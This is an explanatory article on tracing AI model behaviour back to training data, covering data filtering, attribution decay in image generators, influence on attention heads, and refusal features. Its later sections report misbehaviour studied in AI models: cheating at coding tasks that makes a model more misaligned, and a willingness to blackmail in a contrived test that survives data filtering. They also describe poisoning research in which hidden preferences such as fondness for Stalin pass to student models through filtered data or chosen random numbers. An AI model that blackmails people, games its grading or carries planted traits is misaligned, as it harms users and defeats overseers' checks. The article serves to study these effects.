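In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with assistant-like habits, such as using bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, ranked the examples in several ways, and retrained without the top 10%. For nearly every habit, this worked no better than removing random examples. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50, contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 2,500 selected examples did not make the phrase less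 common. Even stripping all the bold formatting from the training text didn't stop the model from using it.

The ranking methods worked in some cases. When Rosser and Lee mixed harmless conversations with an equal number that gave risky financial advice, a language model acting as judge found nearly all the risky ones, and removing them eliminated the broader misbehaviour they had caused. Filtering could also reduce the habit of refusing harmful requests. As for the habits that filtering could not reduce, Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to play an assistant before fine-tuning, and that almost any chat data brings out the whole character. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same habits. The experiment used a small sample and a light form of fine-tuning, so full-scale training might produce different results.

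### Removing one image, or one artist

If removing thousands of documents can change so little, removing one may change nothing. But poor rankings could also explain these small effects, so a proper test has to remove documents exactly and try every one. Dai and Gifford (2026) did this for image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*.

Diffusion models produce an image by removing random noise step by step. Dai and Gifford replaced the single model with an ensemble of smaller ones, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their predictions at each step. To see what the ensemble would have done without a particular training image, they switched off every model trained on it.

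The difficulty is removing one image's influence without also losing all trace of other images. Suppose there are four components and each image is used to train two of them. There are six possible pairs, so six images can each have a different one. If image A helped train components 1 and 2, removing its influence means switching off both. Image B, which helped train 1 and 3, still has influence through component 3. With 22 components and each image used in 11 of them, there are 705,432 possible combinations, so a few dozen training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

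For each generated image $y$, Dai and Gifford removed every unit of training data in turn and generated the image again from the same noise. A unit could be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. If $y_{-i}$ is the result without unit $i$, and $d$ is a measure of the difference between two images, then the "counterfactual radius" is

$$\mathrm{CR}(y) = \max_i \, d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

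A small radius means that no single unit made much difference. Across 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford call this "attribution decay". They found it whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by content, and whether the units were images, people or artists.

Resemblance became a poor guide to influence when the training set grew from 1,336 artworks to 50,000. With the smaller set, one generated picture most resembled *Man in Prayer*, a painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works from the set changed the picture considerably. With the larger set, another picture most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it almost the same.

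One image is a smaller share of a larger training set, which could explain why it matters less. To control for this, Dai and Gifford divided training sets of different sizes into 96 equal parts and removed one part at a time, which kept the share constant. The radius still fell as the sets grew. It also fell when they dropped the ensembles and trained 1,282 ordinary models from scratch, all but two with one image missing, although this was feasible only for sets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits.

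How often an image counts as unattributable depends on how small a change one ignores. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whatever training data was removed. Dai and Gifford also conclude that attribution to a single source is practically impossible for today's commercial generators, which can learn from a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as in their largest experiment. The trend makes this conclusion plausible, but they note that large generators do occasionally produce near-copies of training images, about one in a million.

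### Would the same hold for a language model?

*When AI art has no author* (2026), an account of the study by the researchers' university, MIT, calls this an open question. Dai and Gifford expect decay in other kinds of model too, because they think redundancy in the data causes it. If a model can learn the same thing from many images, it doesn't need any one of them.

Training text is redundant. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns a fact once it has read five pages that state it. If 50 pages state it, removing any one leaves 49, and the model's answer stays the same. By Dai and Gifford's test, none of the 50 pages has any influence, even though removing all of them would erase the fact. The boiled-egg example showed a milder form of the same pattern.

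The answer may still depend on the pages that state it. Dai and Gifford did not test removing several sources together, as they acknowledged in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), by the artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz, Dai similarly says that a generator could imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without being trained on it if parodies and other traces remained in the data, but that without any artworks at all "the model wouldn't exist".

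Experiments on language models suggest that repetition in the training data partly protects many facts from removal. In *Rewriting History* (2025), removing pretraining documents relevant to a fact consistently made models less likely to learn it, but they still learned some of the facts. The Allen Institute for AI describes a study of OLMo 7B in which facts that appeared more often in the corpus were harder to make the model unlearn.

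Other sentences can make up for a missing one without stating the same thing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined how models learn 15 points of grammar, including from sentences that don't contain the construction being learned. In all 75 comparisons, removing the most influential of these indirect examples and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. So a group of documents can have a measurable effect even when its connection to the answer is far from obvious.

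Rare facts are the most likely exception. If only one page in the corpus gives the date a village school opened, no other page can replace it. But one page may also be too little for the model to learn the date. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models learned almost nothing about people who appeared very rarely. In the simplified example, where the model learns a fact only if at least five pages state it, removing one page changes the answer only when exactly five do. Real learning has no such sharp threshold, but a single page should matter most for facts the model has only just learned.

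*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) added documents to the training of OLMo 2 and found that even a single exposure had a measurable effect, which grew in proportion to the number of copies. About nine-tenths of the effect remained after post-training. Documents that weren't added also showed some effect if they came from the same domain as added ones. This kind of evidence can help show that a document was in the corpus, but not that it changed the answer to a particular question.

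Long passages that a model reproduces word for word, like the Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, are another exception if we count works rather than files. If the corpus contained several copies of the book, removing one might have made no difference. Testing the effect of removing single web pages would then miss the book's influence, which would show up if every copy were removed. For this reason, Dai and Gifford expect that deleting duplicates could make attribution easier.

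Researchers would also have to decide what counts as the same answer. A chatbot that always picks the most probable token can give an identical short answer even after its probabilities have shifted slightly. In a long answer, a tiny shift can change one word, and every later word then depends on the new one. The two versions may differ widely in wording but have the same meaning, so comparing them word by word would exaggerate the document's influence.

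*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that might make such a test practical. It has a billion weights and treats about 6 million Wikipedia articles as separate sources, and its developers can remove any of them without retraining. The removal may be less complete than in Dai and Gifford's ensembles, because the model also learns jointly from all its sources. A single article would also probably matter more in this model than a single page does in a commercial chatbot, because Wikipedia usually covers a subject in one main article, while the web may cover it in hundreds of pages.

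## Can an active association be traced to the documents that formed it?

Attribution graphs show which associations a model used but don't trace them to documents. Influence methods rank documents by their estimated effect on an answer, without showing what the model learned from each one. Suppose a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a page ranks highly for its influence on that answer. The page might have strengthened the link from Dallas to Texas, the link from Texas to Austin, or only a general tendency to produce a city name after the word "capital". To connect the two kinds of result, researchers have started to measure documents' influence on parts of a model instead of on its answers.

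### Changing the target of the calculation

Influence functions usually estimate a document's effect on the loss on an answer, but the same calculation works for any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a measure of how well one component does its job. If $f$ is the measure and $c$ stands for the component's own weights, the influence of document $z$ on the component is

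$$-\nabla_c f^\top\, H_c^{-1}\, \nabla_c L(z)$$

where $H_c$ is the curvature of the training loss for those weights alone. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the slope of the document's loss. A positive score means that giving the document more weight would strengthen the component.

Suppose that in a toy model the score of "Austin" is $a + b$, where $a$ is the weight of the link from Texas to Austin and $b$ is the weight of the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A page listing state capitals raises $a$ by 0.3, and a page about buses between Dallas and Austin raises $b$ by 0.3. Both pages raise the score by 0.3, so a ranking by influence on the answer ranks them equally. If we set $f = a$ to measure influence on the link from Texas to Austin alone, the list of capitals scores 0.3 and the bus page scores 0.

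In a real model, researchers must first find the weights that carry the association and choose a sensible $f$. Chen and colleagues therefore began with two well-understood kinds of attention head.

### Copying heads and repetitive text

A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. An induction head continues patterns that have already appeared in the text. If "Michael Batkin" appears in a story and "Michael" appears again later, the induction head raises the score of "Batkin". It can do this because a previous-token head has recorded, at "Batkin", that the token before it was "Michael".

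For previous-token heads, $f$ was the average share of attention that went to the preceding position in random text. For induction heads, $f$ was the total amount by which the head raised the score of the token that had come next in the previous repetition, measured on repeated blocks of random tokens.

The researchers trained four Pythia models from scratch, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. Each head formed within the first 2,000 training steps, so they scored every training sample from the period when it emerged. There were about a million such samples for the induction head in the smallest model.

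Many of the samples that most strengthened the induction heads would not interest a human reader. They included XML files full of encoded data, program code, LaTeX, database rows and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Induction heads copy repeated patterns, so it makes sense that such text would strengthen them. The top 10% of the helpful samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

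The researchers then repeated the training with the same settings, data order and random seeds. In some runs they blocked the updates from the highest-scoring samples (at most about a tenth of those scored), and in others they added extra copies of these samples. Blocking the updates delayed or weakened both kinds of head, and adding copies made them form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little or no effect.

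But much as with the image generators, no small set of documents was essential to the induction heads. The models eventually reached similar induction scores with or without the high-scoring samples, which mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. The induction head in the smallest model still developed noticeably when the researchers blocked 95% of all samples for a while.

To test whether any repetitive text would have worked equally well, Chen and colleagues added other samples that matched the chosen ones in their repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and other properties. The samples chosen by influence had a larger effect, so the influence scores contained more information than a count of repetitions would.

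The researchers also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 describe the patterns in the smallest model's top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate artificial text with the same patterns. Adding this text to training raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10% to 16%. For the largest model, patterns from the smallest model's samples worked better than patterns from its own top samples, raising its score by 9.8% rather than 2.6%. The calculation had therefore mostly identified a kind of text that helps with copying, and invented files could replace the particular ones it found.

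The interventions also changed behaviour. Models made less use of earlier text to predict later text when their induction heads were weaker, and more when the heads were stronger. No one has come closer to tracing a chain from documents through a component to a model's behaviour. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same repetitive samples could have taught other components to copy as well. Chen and colleagues accept that hidden common causes remain possible.

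### From a skill to a fact

Copying is a general skill that most texts give a model some practice in. A fact such as Michael Jordan's sport is a harder target. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model answer wrongly about a fact usually requires altering many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent things related to the fact, which is more encouraging than the failed search for athletes' sports in Pythia, but no single neuron would be an adequate target for an influence calculation.

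A neuron can also help the model recall several facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the score of "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the text is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. A list of the documents that shaped this neuron could well include both security manuals and Bible commentaries. To trace either fact, researchers would need an $f$ that measures how a group of neurons contributes to recalling that fact.

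Chen and colleagues tried their method on features from a sparse autoencoder for the 70-million-weight Pythia model. The top samples for a feature that responds to LaTeX contained LaTeX, but so would passages that merely activate the feature. The researchers did no retraining to show that these samples had helped to form it. Their outline for features also limits the calculation to the autoencoder's own weights. Researchers train the autoencoder after the language model is finished, so the language model's training documents never adjusted those weights. It is unclear what can be learned about the model itself from a score based on them.

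The method also counts only a document's direct effect on the chosen component. A document that improved a previous-token head may have helped the induction head that depends on it, but the induction head's score would not include that help. In the Dallas example, a page that taught the model that Dallas is in Texas could be essential to the answer but score zero for the link from Texas to Austin.

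Components can also substitute for one another. In the 160-million-weight model, some interventions weakened one induction head considerably while other heads grew stronger. A correct trace of the weakened head would then misrepresent the model's ability to copy.

### Tracing a whole behaviour through features

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, avoid having to find the right component first. They studied refusals in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a chat model with about 3 billion weights, and fitted a formula that predicts its tendency to refuse from 75 features in one layer:

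$$\text{refusal tendency} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{75} W_j\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $W_j$ is its coefficient. They then simulated a single training step on one example, measured how the features and the refusal tendency changed across thousands of test prompts, and estimated the new coefficients. The changes in the coefficients show which links between features and refusal the example would strengthen or weaken.

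The analysis covered 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half ordinary helpful answers. Individual examples often affected several features at once, and some mainly affected a feature they were not meant to change. Training without such examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all the examples.

This describes what each document changes, which an ordinary influence ranking does not. The formula is weak, though. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the prompts, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 68.0%. It did better on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% against 50%. Habibi and colleagues therefore treat the coefficients as a rough guide and not as the model's full decision rule. The simulated step also shows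 how an example would change the finished chat model, not how earlier documents led it to refuse.

### A model built around named concepts

Developers can also build a model so that its concepts have names from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block at a time.

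The team's labelling system, Atlas, collected hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then attached these concepts to passages totalling over a trillion tokens. Steerling was trained to predict both the concepts in a passage and its missing tokens.

The concepts sit in a module between the main network and the final step that scores the vocabulary. Their contributions simply add up. In simplified form, the score of a token $y$ is

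$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the activity of concept $k$, $e_k$ is its direction, $W_y$ is the row for token $y$ in the final matrix, and $r$ is everything that the named concepts don't cover. Suppose the concept "Texas" adds 2 points to the score of "Austin", "state capitals" adds 3 and the remainder adds 1. The total is exactly 6, and switching off "Texas" lowers it to 4. A sparse autoencoder gives only an approximate copy of the activations, so it can't offer an exact sum like this.

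However, the sum covers only the last step, not how the network below activated "Texas". For some answers, much of the score may also come from the unnamed remainder. In the team's tests, a larger share of the predictions went through the named concepts when models were trained with more compute. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

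Steerling also returns training passages for a piece of generated text, but these don't complete the trace. Madsen and colleagues state that the system retrieves them by similarity and does not estimate their causal effect. Similarity of internal states did very badly in the retraining tests on GPT-2 small. Steerling's internal states may be better suited to the task, since training tied them to concepts, but only a removal test could show whether they are.

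The Atlas labels offer a more direct connection. The developers know which passages explicitly trained the concept "Texas" because those passages carried its label. But even if each passage has only one label, a trillion tokens divided among 33,000 concepts averages about 30 million tokens per concept. The labels therefore narrow down the documents behind a concept but don't identify which ones mattered for a given answer.

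### When reading the documents doesn't help

The documents that form an association don't always look relevant once found, though the ones discussed so far have. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up the other model's traits even after researchers have removed every answer that obviously displays them. In *GhostBusters* (2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used this effect to test attribution methods on a case where they knew the right answer.

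Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by an AI, describes the study's set-up and results. A "teacher" copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B was instructed to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and then answered ordinary prompts. A filter removed open references to the subject, but a "student" copy trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. There were 4,000 of these poisoned answers, each with a clean counterpart.

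A method called GradDiff searched for the hidden trait without being given the subject. For the four subjects, it produced the labels "US politics", "devotional language", "Soviet history" and "British spelling". The labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less clearly connected to the subjects. GradDiff's labels are good clues, but British spelling is not the same as fondness for Britain, so an investigator would still have to guess the trait and test for it.

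The researchers also looked for the responsible documents, this time knowing which trait they were tracing. Their new method, SwapMagic, chooses which answers to exchange for their twins. It builds on MAGIC, which tracks influence through every training step. When trained on all the poisoned answers, the student mentioned the favoured subject 63% of the time. The table shows how often it did so after two kinds of exchange.

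| How the researchers chose the answers | 1% of poisoned answers exchanged for clean ones | 50% of clean answers exchanged for poisoned ones |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 54% | 5% |
| MAGIC | 37% | 9% |
| SwapMagic | 31% | 66% |

Replacing only 1% of the answers with clean versions halved the effect, which is surprising because the trait seemed to be spread across the whole set. The original answers may still have caused less than half of the effect, since the clean versions may have actively trained the student against the trait.

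The last column shows that the effects of single documents do not always add up to the effect of the whole set. A random half of the poisoned answers produced no mentions, while the half that SwapMagic chose produced slightly more than the full set. Some of the answers SwapMagic left out may therefore have worked against the trait, or mattered only in certain combinations.

The methods were slow and expensive to run. According to Barlark, the researchers also call their test unrealistically favourable, because it makes the effects of small changes to a training run unusually easy to estimate. Their preliminary attempts in more realistic settings failed, and they did not have time to improve on them.

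One of those more realistic problems concerns Google's Gemini models. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, training on a different teacher's answers removed these two traits, but dropping the prompts did not. So a document's measured contribution depends on what, if anything, replaces it. Engels and Nanda don't yet know exactly which examples, or which of their properties, allow such traits to survive filtering.

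Influence estimates can identify training data that no reader could pick out. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models to continue lists of random numbers. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal, then left out the numbers predicted to push it away. Models trained on the rest became more likely to choose the elephant. In this preliminary work, the most effective numbers varied between models, and even between runs of the same model with a different random seed or data order.

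Clean documents can also help form an association. In one experiment in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all with a prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the trained model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned responses about 7% of the time, much as it had before training. When they mixed in clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that the cheating examples made up a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16%.

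Their explanation is that in the cheating examples the special prompt and the coding task always appear together, so the model can link the bad behaviour to either one. The clean examples contain the task without the bad behaviour, which leaves the prompt as the better predictor of that behaviour. A trace of this link would therefore have to include clean examples that contain neither the prompt nor the bad behaviour. Anyone who checked documents one at a time would judge these clean examples harmless.

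### What a full trace would contain

To trace "Austin" from start to finish, an investigator would have to find the link from Texas to Austin among the activations, identify the weights that carry it, and find the documents that gave those weights their values. They would then have to retrain the model without those documents and check that the link weakened and that this changed the answer. Researchers have shown some of these steps, but in different models.

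| Step | Where researchers have shown it | What they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Find associations behind an answer and change the answer by altering them | Claude 3.5 Haiku, for some prompts | Weights |
| Find the weights that carry an association | Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, for two kinds of attention head; only partly for facts, in larger models | Weights |
| Rank documents by their influence on those weights | The same Pythia models; also OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion weights, but without retraining | Weights and corpus |
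| Retrain without the top documents and find the component weaker or slower to form | The same Pythia models | Corpus and a repeatable training run |
| Show that the answer changes because the association is weaker | Partly, for copying in the Pythia models; apparently never for a fact | All of these |

The ranking step is feasible for a model of useful size. It took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, compared with about 12 for the smallest Pythia. The top-ranked samples included repeated phrases, tables of months and values, and lists of similar search terms, which fits what an induction head does. But Chen and colleagues judged that full retraining would take too much compute at that size, so nobody knows whether removing these samples would have affected the head.

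Some of the gaps are easier to fill by tracing an association to a training stage. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after fine-tuning, which helped them find the neurons behind hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. The comparison needs both versions of the weights but no training documents. It can show that an association changed during fine-tuning, but not which examples changed it. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had learned earlier, so a behaviour that first appears in fine-tuning may depend on documents from earlier training.

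Outside investigators often have only the finished model and perhaps some documents they suspect. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that investigators in this situation have to ask a different question, which is how sensitive the model is to a document. Investigators can measure this, for instance, by training the model further and averaging over several runs. The results can show which documents would still affect the association, but a document that formed it early in training may no longer have any measurable effect.
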